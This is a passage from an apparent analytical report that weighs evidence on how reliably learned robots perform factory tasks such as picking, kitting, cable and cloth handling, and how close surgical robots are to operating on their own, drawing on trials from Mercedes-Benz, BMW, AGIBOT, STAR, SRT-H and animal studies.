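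Waymo's timeline also leaves out the companies that failed. By 2022, Cruise was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco without drivers. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, as its software was designed to do after a collision. It had not detected that she was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The case shows that a preprogrammed safety response can be wrong when the system misjudges the situation.

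### Does the same interval apply to other robots?

Waymo's 5 to 13 years from demonstration to public service come from a single, successful project. Cruise started in 2013 and had ample money and a working product, but still withdrew. Treating Waymo's timeline as typical ignores the projects that never succeeded, so the expected wait after a robot's first good demonstration is longer than Waymo's.

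Some later robots may develop faster than driverless cars did. Much of the technology for learned control did not exist in 2007, including the large pretrained networks that many current robots start from. Developers can also choose tasks in which failures do less harm. A factory robot that drops a part inside a safety cage endangers nobody, so its owner can put it to work early and improve it on the job.

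In other ways, driving was the easier problem. The car was a mature product that already worked under human control. Driving involves little contact, and a taxi on a city street can usually stop when it is in trouble, although the Cruise crash shows there are exceptions. Surgery has neither advantage, and developers of surgical robots cannot run millions of unsupervised attempts on patients to find rare failures.

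The demonstrations also need to be comparable. A surgical robot that works on organs prepared by researchers is closer to the 2007 race than to the 2015 ride, because in both cases people arranged the conditions and excluded the difficult cases. Its developers should therefore be compared with Waymo at the start of the longer interval.

Waymo's success under one set of driving conditions did not automatically extend to the next, and the same will probably be true of robots in manufacturing and surgery. Waymo's first public driverless rides on a freeway came five years after its first in Phoenix. By then it had data from well over 100 million miles of city driving, yet the freeway service was shut down twice in its first 13 months. A factory robot that has mastered one station, or a surgical robot that has mastered one step in healthy tissue, may need a similar round of testing and repair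 for each new kind of part or patient.

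## Which factory jobs can learned robots do reliably?

Learned robots are most reliable at picking things up and putting them somewhere else. Warehouses use them commercially for this, and some factories use them at single stations. They are much less reliable at assembly, where parts have to fit together. The evidence is weaker than for driverless taxis. Almost every published success rate comes from a company that makes the robot or its software, and few of these companies report how often a person had to help.

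### What programmed machines leave to people

Programmed machines already do much of the repetitive work in large factories, such as welding car frames, placing electronic components and moving vials between fixed positions. There are 151 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide, according to an industry federation cited in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026).

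People do the jobs where engineers can't control the position or shape of the parts in advance, such as connecting flexible cables or picking loose brackets out of a bin. Cloth deforms under too much force and slips under too little, which is why Lou Lingtong, general manager of the sewing-technology company Aitu, told Xinhua that handling it is "like picking up tofu". A robot's arm may also not fit inside a cramped housing. People also notice when a machine jams, clear it and restart it.

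It is unclear how much a robot that could do all this would be worth, and Epoch AI describes two views. One is that manufacturers have already divided their work into narrow tasks for machines and thinking tasks for people, so few jobs are left for a more dexterous robot. The other is that cheaper, more general robots would let smaller firms automate work that doesn't justify the cost of a custom assembly line. Clothing factories fit the second view better. They still need many manual workers, and Lou says they cannot recruit enough people or persuade them to stay.

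### Epoch AI's ratings

In 2026, Epoch AI rated five industrial tasks by how close robots are to doing them commercially. It based the ratings on the robots' success rate, types of failure, speed compared with a person's, cost, operating constraints, and ability to transfer the skill to new objects and places. It excluded scripted and teleoperated machines, and rated each task by the best robot available, whatever its shape.

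The scale has five stages. At the "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of the task. At "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. At "validated in lab", they have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled surroundings. "Pilot deployment" is real use within a limited area or scope. "Production deployment" is commercial use that has proven its economic value and meets the industry's safety and quality standards.

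| Task | Epoch AI's rating | What robots had done |
|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Plugged cables into ports that were easy to reach |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Positioned one type of plank while a person drove the screws |
| Insert small objects, such as keys, precisely | Significant limits in lab | Used keys and laced shoes, usually at a third to a fifth of human speed |
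| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Sorted for an hour with about 95% accuracy, at a quarter of human speed |
| Pick items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Worked in warehouses with over 99% reliability |

The top rating is based mainly on two machines. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items as different as books and bags of sweets from storage pods and stows them in compartments at close to human speed. It calls for a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, although an employee has to bring it to the right place first. The reliability figure comes from interviews with roboticists, who estimated it at above 99% and possibly 99.9%. Interviews are weaker evidence than a published record, but customers probably wouldn't keep paying for a machine that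 often dropped their goods. Epoch AI also describes such machines as purpose-built, so their success does not show that a general robot model could do the same work.

Assembly is much further behind. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of connector with 100% success, but it took 27 seconds for each, and the connectors were rigid. No robot had attempted the whole PC task, which requires routing flexible cables through narrow gaps and producing a working computer. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lock at about a fifth of human speed. Across the set of challenge tasks that included this one, it succeeded in about 52% of attempts on average. A ByteDance robot threaded shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time. None of these robots had shown that it could handle a different lock or shoe. Epoch AI points out that without that ability, a machine built and programmed for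 the one task would do it better.

The rating for package sorting is out of date. Epoch AI knew of no real deployment when it made the assessment, but by July 2026 Xinhua was reporting that customers had deployed the G2 robot for jobs including logistics sorting. Gasgoo's *Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026) cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that 4.9% of the 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, or about 1,100, went to warehouses and logistics. "Pilot deployment" seems a better description. A higher rating would need evidence of reliability and speed in daily use.

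The low ratings for assembly still look right. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot running a model Google DeepMind released in July 2026 unscrewed a light bulb on 92% of attempts but screwed one in on only 36%. Screwing in a bulb requires the robot to line up the threads before turning it, while removing one only requires gripping and turning. Most assembly work has a similar alignment step.

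### The main production trials

The table lists the factory trials with the most informative published figures.

| Robot and site | Job | Amount of work | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Picking loose brackets and arranging them in trays | Not disclosed | 96% | Not disclosed |
| Figure 02 at BMW | Loading sheet metal for welding | 1,250 hours | Target: over 99% per shift | Target: 84 seconds per cycle |
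| G2 at Longcheer | Inspecting tablets, sorting defects and moving materials | 64,828 tasks in about 64 hours | 99.99% | About 1,000 tasks an hour for the whole group |
| G2 at another electronics maker | Not specified | 2,283 tasks in 8 hours | No errors | 12.6 seconds per task |
| Humanoids at CATL | Plugging connectors into battery packs | Not stated | 99% | Human speed |
| Aitu's robots at clothing factories | Separating pieces of fabric | Not stated | 97% for one fabric type | Not stated |

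### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz and BMW

Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets from randomly filled bins and placed them in trays in the order the cars on the line would need them, a job manufacturers call kitting. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER tracked the workflow, while its Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, moved the arms and hands.

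Robots have long struggled with loose parts in a heap, so 96% is a good result. It also seems to have taken little preparation. According to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training improved the model considerably and that its performance fell only slightly on the real line. Google DeepMind had also used another of its models to generate thousands of simulated attempts and virtual copies of the workplace.

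But Abel notes that a human worker does this job with practically no errors, and that a 4% failure rate matters on a car line. If that rate applies to each bracket and the robot handles one every 20 seconds, it would fail about seven times an hour. If a tray held ten brackets, the robot would fill only about two out of three trays without a failure.

The harm depends on the type of failure. A robot that drops a bracket and picks up another loses a few seconds, but if it puts the wrong bracket in a tray, a worker further down the line gets a part that does not fit. Google DeepMind has not published a breakdown of the failures. 宋 points out that it has also not published the length of the trial, the number of attempts or the pace of the line. The robot worked autonomously, which rules out remote control but not a technician standing nearby. Google DeepMind calls the trial a proof of concept.

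The robot company Figure ran a much longer trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its Figure 02 humanoid took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a fixture, and a conventional programmed robot then welded them. BimmerLife's *humanoid robot figure 02 flexes upgrades at bmw plant spartanburg* (2024) reported that the robot had to cut four minutes from its cycle to meet production standards. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the required cycle as 84 seconds, including 37 for loading. If BimmerLife meant the same requirement, the robot must at first have taken more than five minutes.

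Figure also set targets of more than 99% correct loading per shift and no interventions, so nobody should have to pause or reset the robot. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot with 99% accuracy would load about four fixtures wrongly. Meeting both targets is demanding because the robot would have to deal with those four errors without anyone stopping it. The targets describe what BMW's line needed and don't measure the robot's actual performance.

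Assembly Magazine reports that the robots worked ten-hour weekday shifts totaling 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. At three parts per cycle, that is about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds. The robots may have spent much of that time waiting for the line, so this average does not measure how fast they could work. The totals show that a learned robot can do useful work on a production line for months, but not that it can keep up an 84-second cycle for a whole shift.

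In June 2026, the newer Figure 03 took over a different job at the plant, parts sequencing, in which it moves components from containers into a trolley and then pulls the trolley along (Boeriu, 2026, *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina*). This is probably an easier place to start than a welding fixture, because workers can prepare trolleys ahead of time and a short delay need not stop the line. Even so, Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, said in August that the robots were "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*). BMW is expanding its work with humanoids at Spartanburg and in Leipzig, but eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) still describes that work as testing.

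Other carmakers have announced more than they have shown. According to Carscoops, Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to have its robots organise parts for human assembly workers. Tesla stopped building two car models in part of its California factory to make room to build its Optimus humanoid. This commits a lot of money and space, but a company can build many robots before they are any good at factory work.

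### The G2 in electronics factories

AGIBOT's G2 robot has the best published success rate in a factory. *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł. AGIBOT G2 udowadnia skuteczność w prawdziwej fabryce!* (Wojciechowska, 2026) describes a six-day livestream from a plant in Nanchang where the electronics company Longcheer makes tablets. Several G2 robots inspected tablets, sorted out defective ones and moved materials alongside human workers and other machines. They completed 64,828 tasks and helped produce 17,625 tablets.

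A success rate of 99.99% over that many tasks means about six failures, or one every ten hours for the whole group. Wojciechowska says the robots worked for over 64 hours without a break, but spread over six days that is about 11 hours a day, so they more likely worked in daily shifts.

The livestream makes this trial more convincing than an edited video would, because the company could not cut out a bad hour. But the result comes from AGIBOT, the robot's maker, and Longcheer is its customer. Viewers also could not easily tell whether a robot had passed a defective tablet or whether someone off camera had corrected a mistake. An independent count of defective tablets and human corrections would settle both questions.

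The run of 2,283 tasks without an error took place at a different electronics manufacturer. Xinhua calls the G2's maker PIABOT Robotics instead of AGIBOT, but the two reports probably describe the same machine. As the earlier calculation showed, a robot that averages several failures per shift could still complete one shift without any. The Nanchang trial is therefore stronger evidence, even though the robots made some errors there.

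The clearest case of a robot working faster than a person also involves a G2. On a line for car safety equipment, a worker needed about 18 seconds to cut screw threads in the holes of an aluminium seat-belt part. The robot's best time was 12.9 seconds. At that pace it would finish 40% more parts per hour than the worker, but its average may be slower. The part is rigid and always has the same shape, so a programmed machine could probably do this job too.

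### Cables and cloth

Flexible materials are a better test of learned control. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and it says they are 99% reliable and work at human speed. Epoch AI considers this notable because the cables are flexible, but it kept its low rating for cable work because the sockets are easy to reach. CATL's result suggests that robots can manage a flexible cable when the connector, the socket and the space around them stay the same.

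A 99% success rate per connector may still be too low for a pack with many connectors. If a pack had 20, the robot would complete only 82% of packs without an error. A loose connector is also a more serious error than a dropped bracket, because it can leave the factory inside a product. CATL would need a separate electrical test to catch loose connectors, as it presumably would with human workers.

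Even picking up a single piece of cloth is hard for a robot. Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric, lift them, lay them flat and align them for sewing. Three Chinese clothing manufacturers, Sunrise Group, Eifini and Chenfeng Group, are testing them on jobs such as loading sewing machines and positioning material for machines that attach pockets. Aitu says its robots successfully separate pieces 97% of the time, for one type of product and one type of fabric, and that more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets quality standards. If the second figure covers only the pieces that the robots separated successfully, about 95 of every 100 attempts produce acceptable sewing.

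Aitu estimates that a robot this efficient would pay for itself in about 18 months. The estimate depends on how much human work the robot replaces, and someone still has to handle the pieces it fails to separate.

Robots have made more progress on simpler cloth work. Epoch AI reports that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human interventions, at about 60% of human speed. In commercial use, DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Towels and napkins are uniform, and a badly folded one can easily be refolded, whereas a misaligned piece in sewing may ruin the garment.

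### Legs, wheels or a fixed base?

The G2, which has the highest success rate in the table of trials, has wheels instead of legs, although manufacturers and journalists often call it a humanoid. Wojciechowska describes it as a humanlike upper body on a mobile base. Its result is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that the humanoid shape is rarely the best one for industrial work.

Picking allows the most direct comparison between robot bodies, because robots of every shape do it. Vulcan, which has a fixed base, and Stretch, which has wheels, both seem to exceed 99% reliability in warehouses. Apollo 2, which has legs, reached 96% at Mercedes-Benz. But the jobs are too different to attribute this gap to the robots' bodies, since picking a particular bracket out of a heap is harder than lifting a box off a stack.

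Google DeepMind's tests from July 2026 come closer to a fair comparison, because robots with different bodies ran models from the same family. According to Humanoid Guide, a pair of Franka arms with simple grippers succeeded in 74.2% of general pick-and-place attempts. The Apollo humanoid succeeded in 76.3% of attempts to pick objects from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. The humanoid did about as well as the arms when the object was at a convenient height, which a factory can usually arrange, and much worse when it had to reach down while keeping its balance.

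Factory robots may not need legs, because most factory floors are flat. The main argument for legs is that existing buildings were designed for people. A legged robot can climb steps and squeeze between machines, and a factory need not rearrange a station to fit it. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that wheeled robots excel indoors, while a humanoid may do better on uneven ground. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, and its product chief, Sterling Anderson, has said that hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are". Legs may also limit working hours, as Epoch AI gives about two hours per charge for the best four-legged robots, compared with 10 to 20 hours for wheeled ones.

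Ben Armstrong, who directs an industrial research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a broader objection. He told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler automation can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. His argument is persuasive for a job that stays the same for years, but less so when the work changes or when a robot has to walk a trolley across the building, as at BMW. A humanoid can also be the cheaper machine. Epoch AI lists Figure's at $130,000 and estimates that Stretch costs $300,000 to $500,000.

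Factories may not have to commit to one robot shape. Google DeepMind (2026) says a smaller version of its model can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. If that holds in production, a company could use the same software on a fixed arm at one station and a wheeled robot at the next.

### From a good trial to a full shift

A robot can replace a worker for a shift only if it keeps up with the line, handles product changes, runs for hours unattended and recovers when something goes wrong. Published trials test some of these abilities more than others.

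Epoch AI finds that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but that long hours can make up for this. A robot working at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day can match a person working eight hours. Over the same 20 hours, DYNA's napkin folder, at 60% of human speed, would do 12 hours' worth of human work, and Figure's package sorter, at 25%, would do five hours' worth.

A robot that is too slow for a moving line cannot catch up by working through the night. If a car arrives every 84 seconds, the robot must supply each car's parts within 84 seconds. A robot that usually takes 75 seconds but needs 120 for every tenth car averages less than 84, but it still delays the line at every tenth car unless the factory keeps a small stock of finished parts after the station. Today's robots are therefore better suited to jobs that can be done ahead of time, such as kitting and folding,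 than to jobs paced by the line.

A change of product can cancel out the gains from a successful trial. According to Gasgoo, Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said that its robots in car factories can do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task. Unitree began that work in 2024 and has not yet expanded it on a large scale.

If retraining takes three weeks, a robot loses about 3% of its working time when it makes a car bracket that stays the same for two years, but three-quarters in a clothing factory that changes its fabric every four weeks. The factory could do some of the training in advance on a spare robot, but it would still need samples of the new fabric and people to run the training. Aitu's figure of 97% for a single fabric type is therefore much less useful to a fashion manufacturer than to one that sews the same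 uniform all year.

The longest trials are encouraging about endurance, but their running times don't show how long the robots can work unattended. A robot can run for 1,250 hours with a technician beside it throughout. DYNA's 24-hour run is much shorter but is better evidence of unattended operation, because nobody intervened. Some problems also appear only with time, so a trial of a few days is unlikely to reveal a gripper that wears out after three months. Xinhua mentions dust and reflections that confuse the cameras, heat, and wear on components from continuous operation.

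A robot's ability to recover from problems probably matters most for reliability. Trials usually measure only the main movement, but a person working at a station also refills the bins, notices bad batches of parts, picks up fallen items and clears jams. Lou says humanoid robots can perform individual processes well but cannot run an entire production flow without people.

A robot that sometimes needs help can still save labour if one person looks after several machines. If a robot handles a part every 20 seconds and each failure takes a technician two minutes to fix, a robot with a 96% success rate needs more than 14 minutes of help an hour, so one technician can look after at most four. At 99.9%, each robot needs about 20 seconds of help an hour, and one technician could look after dozens, even allowing for time spent walking between them. In a factory using robots like the one at Mercedes-Benz,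 reducing failures would save more labour than speeding up the arms.

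## How close are robots to operating on patients by themselves?

Some robots, such as those used in laser eye surgery, already cut human tissue without a surgeon steering them. They follow a plan made beforehand, on a target that holds still. Soft tissue moves and changes shape, so developers are turning to robots controlled by software trained on data. These robots have completed single stages of an operation on organs outside the body and in a few live animals, but surgeons supervised the live operations and made some of the decisions.

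### Steered and programmed robots

Most of what hospitals call robotic surgery is teleoperation, in which a surgeon controls the robot. Surgeons also controlled the humanoid robots that operated on pigs in 2026, so those operations are evidence of what the robots' arms and hands can do, not of whether the robots can operate alone.

Programmed robots act alone for part of some treatments. In laser surgery to correct eyesight, an example from Gumbs and colleagues, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. One laser then cuts a flap in the cornea and another removes tissue beneath it, in a fixed sequence that the surgeon only supervises. In bone milling, the surgeon approves a plan and matches it to the position of the patient's bone, and the robot then removes the bone. In stereotactic radiosurgery, a robot delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target inside the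 skull. Gumbs and colleagues also include pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which sense the heartbeat and act on it for years with no clinician involved. They conclude that medicine accepted autonomous devices long ago without calling them autonomous.

This is a fair point about acceptance, but it is weak evidence of how soon a robot could remove a gallbladder on its own. In the eye, bone and brain treatments, the target is rigid or held in place, so the plan stays valid. A pacemaker reads only a few signals and takes one kind of action.

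The AquaBeam robot comes closer to ordinary surgery because it removes soft prostate tissue, using a jet of water. According to *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025), the surgeon first defines the contour of the tissue to remove, along with the angle and depth, and the robot cannot operate outside those limits. It never has to grasp tissue or pull it aside. Robots can therefore perform some programmed surgery on soft tissue, but the work becomes difficult when they have to handle it.

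### The robots American regulators have cleared

Lee and colleagues searched the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, for surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots. On their scale, 42 were at Level 1, at which the surgeon has continuous control, and the other seven were at Level 2 or 3.

| Robot | Level | What it does by itself |
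|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera during keyhole surgery, partly by tracking the surgeon's eyes |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes preset movements that help a doctor steer instruments through blood vessels |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue within the surgeon's contour |
| TMINI | 2 | Compensates for the movements of the surgeon's hand while a handheld tool prepares a knee |
| Mona Lisa 2.0 | 3 | Proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide |
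| TSolution One | 3 | Plans and mills bone for knee and hip replacements |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Tracks hair follicles and harvests them for transplants |

Autonomy rose slowly over the period. Of the 49 robots, 34 were new since 2015, but only one of those, TSolution One, reached Level 3, and the FDA cleared it in the first year of that period. Khanna and colleagues also put AquaBeam at Level 3. They say that most of the more autonomous robots are for hard tissue, which is doubtful because only two of the seven in the table cut bone. Their observation that these robots do jobs with simpler handling than keyhole surgery on soft organs fits better.

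The more autonomous robots more often had clinical test data from patients. All three at Level 3 and three of the four at Level 2 had it, compared with 13 of the 42 at Level 1.

Some of these robots already use machine learning on human patients, mostly in supporting roles. FDA documents mention it for two of the 49, and the makers of three more advertise it. In the two documented cases, it helps align the patient to the plan, move the camera or take measurements. The maker of ARTAS iX says its software uses machine learning to recognise and map hair grafts, which is closer to deciding where to cut. In published trials, SRT-H and the policy that Yee and colleagues trained for appendix removal controlled the instruments themselves, but only on animals or animal organs.

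The FDA has probably cleared more robots since December 2023, when the review's search ended, and some could be at the middle levels of autonomy. But most commercial systems still had no autonomy in January 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

### Stitching intestine with engineered planning

The best-known attempt to automate soft-tissue surgery without a learned policy is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR. It stitches two ends of intestine together, an operation called an anastomosis. STAR first did this in live pigs in 2016, and did it again in 2022 by keyhole surgery, also in live pigs.

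STAR divides the job between a surgeon and several pieces of software. People first place markers visible in near-infrared light on the tissue. A neural network uses the markers and the camera images to find where the stitches should go and to track how the tissue shifts. The software proposes plans for the row of stitches, and the surgeon selects one, changes it if necessary and starts it. A separate controller calculates the path of the arms and times their movements to the animal's breathing, while a force sensor helps keep the right tension on the thread. The neural network only interprets the camera images, and engineers designed the rules that turn its output into movement.

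*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that in four pigs, the STAR robot placed the needle more consistently and made more even stitches than expert surgeons did. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in live animals, it placed about 66% of stitches correctly at the first attempt. Both results can be true because a robot can often redo a poor stitch before moving on. With that first-attempt rate, a robot would be far less impressive at a task that allowed no second try.

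STAR also depended heavily on preparation. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, whose team built it, told The Robot Report that it required specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan, like a car on a carefully mapped route (*Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal*, 2025).

### Learning to clip and cut a gallbladder's tubes

For SRT-H, Krieger's team replaced the rigid plan with imitation learning. The robot is a research version of the da Vinci, and its task is the 17-step stage in which a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and artery.

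SRT-H has two networks. Every three seconds, the upper network uses the five latest endoscope images to generate a verbal instruction for the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also flags whether something has gone wrong and, if so, generates a correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", which replaces the original instruction. The lower network combines the instruction it receives with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments, and outputs about two seconds of movement.

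Because the link is language, a surgeon can read what the robot is about to do and overrule it by speaking a different instruction.

Hansen and colleagues trained the networks on more than 18,000 demonstrations recorded on 34 pig gallbladders, or about 530 per organ. The recordings totaled about 20 hours, so each demonstration averaged around four seconds. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, performed them. To record so many attempts on so few organs, they used clips that did not lock and stopped short of closing the scissors, using a working clip or making a real cut only on the last repetition of each task. The training data therefore included many examples of each movement, but only 34 examples of the anatomy and very few real cuts.

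In some of the recordings, the demonstrator deliberately put an instrument in the wrong place, as if a grasp had missed, and then showed how to recover. This helps limit the compounding errors that come with plain imitation.

The robot had to recover from its own mistakes during the tests. *SRT-H* shows the clip applier approaching both tubes at once until the upper network redirects it to one. In other cases the applier overshoots its target, or the gripper misses the gallbladder, and the robot tries again. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the upper network chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. At one decision every three seconds, a 3% error rate means a wrong step about every 100 seconds. The robot still finished all eight organs, so most of its wrong decisions must have been harmless or short-lived. Until the jaws close, a wrong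 instruction can only send an instrument in the wrong direction for a few seconds, but once they close it could leave a clip on the wrong tube.

SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although it moved its instruments less and more smoothly. For this comparison, the researchers modified the instruments so that they did not clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot perform the same motions on the same organs. During the main tests, the robot paused whenever it needed another clip or scissors, and a person reloaded or exchanged the tool, as a nurse would in an operating room.

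The trial covered only eight organs, all with normal anatomy that people had already exposed. It does not support Krieger's claim to The Robot Report that the new system was like a robot that could drive on any road in any condition. He was more cautious on Science Friday, describing the surgeon as a supervisor who could stop the robot at any time and finish by hand.

### Removing an appendix in live rabbits

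Yee and colleagues extended learned control from separate organs to live animals. They attached a small sensor unit to the shafts of ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded a surgeon removing the appendix from four rabbits. The sensors logged the angle and depth of each instrument and whether its jaws were open. After discarding faulty recordings, the researchers had 849 demonstrations totaling 135 minutes. In most of these, the surgeon rehearsed the cut with the electric current off, and only one recording per animal ended with a real cut.

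They then ran the trained policy on four other rabbits, with two general-purpose robot arms holding a grasper and a cutting instrument. The surgeon still did the following:

- put both instruments in position and checked that they were close to the starting positions in the demonstrations
- handed over control, and could take it back at any moment
- pressed a key to tell the policy which phase it was in: approaching the appendix to grasp it, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting

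Within each phase, the policy moved both arms and controlled when to apply the current that cuts and seals tissue. Each command to apply current had to pass five checks, including that the cutting jaws were closed and that the policy had issued the command twice in a row.

The policy completed the operation in three of the four animals, in 34, 17 and 15 seconds, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments during those runs. In keyhole surgery, each instrument pivots where it passes through the abdominal wall, and a robot arm that drifts from that point can tear the wall. The arms never drifted more than 0.84 millimetres while the policy controlled them, and the limit was 5 millimetres. All the larger drifts that day occurred while a person was steering.

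In the fourth rabbit, the left arm was in an awkward joint position at the handover. A safety program that enforces the joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to the controller, not the policy. That is reasonable for judging the learning method, but a patient would depend on the whole system, which failed in one of four animals. Even without the fourth animal, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate of only 37%. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

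The surgeon contributed a lot by selecting each phase with a key press. Yee and colleagues had built a network to recognise the phase from the video, but during the live operations it agreed with the surgeon only about 25% of the time, because the endoscope's pictures differed from those in its training data. In their simulator, replacing the correct phase with such a network's prediction reduced the share of successful approaches from 81% to 25%. The upper network of SRT-H makes this kind of decision by itself. However, neither system chose its own steps on living tissue, since SRT-H operated on dead tissue and a person chose the phases for the rabbit policy.

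The rabbit study followed earlier live-animal work, described by Yee and colleagues, in which Long and colleagues trained policies in simulation and tested them on three assisting tasks: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips. The rabbit study added the final cut, and the researchers believe it was the first time a learned policy had fired an electrosurgical instrument in a living body.

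### Cameras, thread, endoscopes and bone

Other studies from 2026 tested tasks that would free up an assistant or extend the reach of existing robots. Success rates were mostly between 50% and 100%, and the failures had different causes.

When a surgeon sews a wound, an assistant catches the loose thread after each stitch and holds it taut. Wang and colleagues trained four policies to grasp the thread with a robot. On a silicone pad, the policies succeeded in 50% to 75% of attempts, and usually failed by misjudging depth. In a separate trial, a surgeon sewing with the best policy's help completed 92% of stitches. The higher figure may partly reflect the surgeon adapting to the robot, since a person can bring the thread to the gripper. If so, cooperation makes a mediocre policy more useful, but the 92% doesn't measure the robot's skill alone.

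In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to move a keyhole surgery camera in response to spoken requests. They used 235 demonstrations, totalling only 40 minutes of recording, and tested each of six behaviours ten times on a model of the abdomen.

| Request | Success | Person's average time | Policy's average time |
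|---|---|---|---|
| Move in on a working area | 10 of 10 | 7.4 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| Move back for an overview | 10 of 10 | 6.9 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| Hold still | 10 of 10 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Find an instrument's tip | 8 of 10 | 8.0 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Follow an instrument's tip | 8 of 10 | 13.1 seconds | 34.7 seconds |
| Level the horizon | 5 of 10 | 9.7 seconds | 36.0 seconds |

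The results are weak partly because the policy receives only the current image. It has no record of where it has already searched or which way it was just turning, so it can correct the same error repeatedly. A memory of earlier images might fix this. Levelling the horizon is also poorly defined, because nothing inside an abdomen reliably marks which way is up, and a memory would not fix that.

Automated camera control has advanced further than this small test suggests. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports a system that controlled the view throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects. Compared with human assistance, it was associated with a consistently better view and a lower workload. The software identified the phase of the operation, the surgeon's current action and the visible tissues, then used explicit logic to choose the next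 camera movement rather than simply copying movements from images.

Steering a flexible endoscope into an opening involves contact with tissue, and mistakes can be more dangerous. *EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first combined two existing skills, one for turning towards a target and one for moving forward. The combination looked sound on recorded data, but it made the real machine lunge forward, typically within 0.15 seconds, and people had to press the emergency stop in all 16 attempts.

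An AI coding agent then analysed the failures and revised the policy over four generations, with people authorising each physical run. The revisions included using failed attempts to teach the policy when to stop advancing. Success in a bench model rose from 2 of 21 attempts to 17 of 21. On pig tissue, the final policy succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts, while an experienced operator and a novice each succeeded in all 21 by remote control. The task is not hard by surgical standards, since a novice could do it every time, so a robot that fails about one time in four is still far from mastering it.

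The lunging endoscope also shows how little recorded data can reveal about safety. In their simulator, Yee and colleagues found that the version of their policy with the lowest error on recordings was the most dangerous. They compared versions that differed in how much of the vision network they retrained. As they retrained more of it, the policy matched the surgeon's recorded movements more closely, but the share of runs in which it strained dangerously against the abdominal wall rose from 6% to 69%.

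Bone is easier to operate on, but programmed robots already cut it, so learned control has less to add. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language-action model on recordings from 21 real knee replacements and tested it on artificial bones. The software blocked unsafe sequences, such as starting a cut before aligning the saw. In seven runs, the robot made four of the six standard cuts correctly every time and the other two only four times each. The reported average was 86%, but at most four of the seven knees can have had all six cuts right. Unlike a programmed robot, one with learned control might be able to adjust if something shifted during the operation. However, the bench test had no blood or soft tissue in the way, and the system still relied on tracking markers that a surgeon could easily block.

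### What living tissue adds

Laboratory organs and silicone models leave out most of what makes surgery hard. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of the difference, using policies trained to pick up a needle and to cut a clipped tube. When trained only on demonstrations with artificial models, the policies often went to the wrong place or depth on real tissue, and in the cutting task they sometimes approached the wrong tube.

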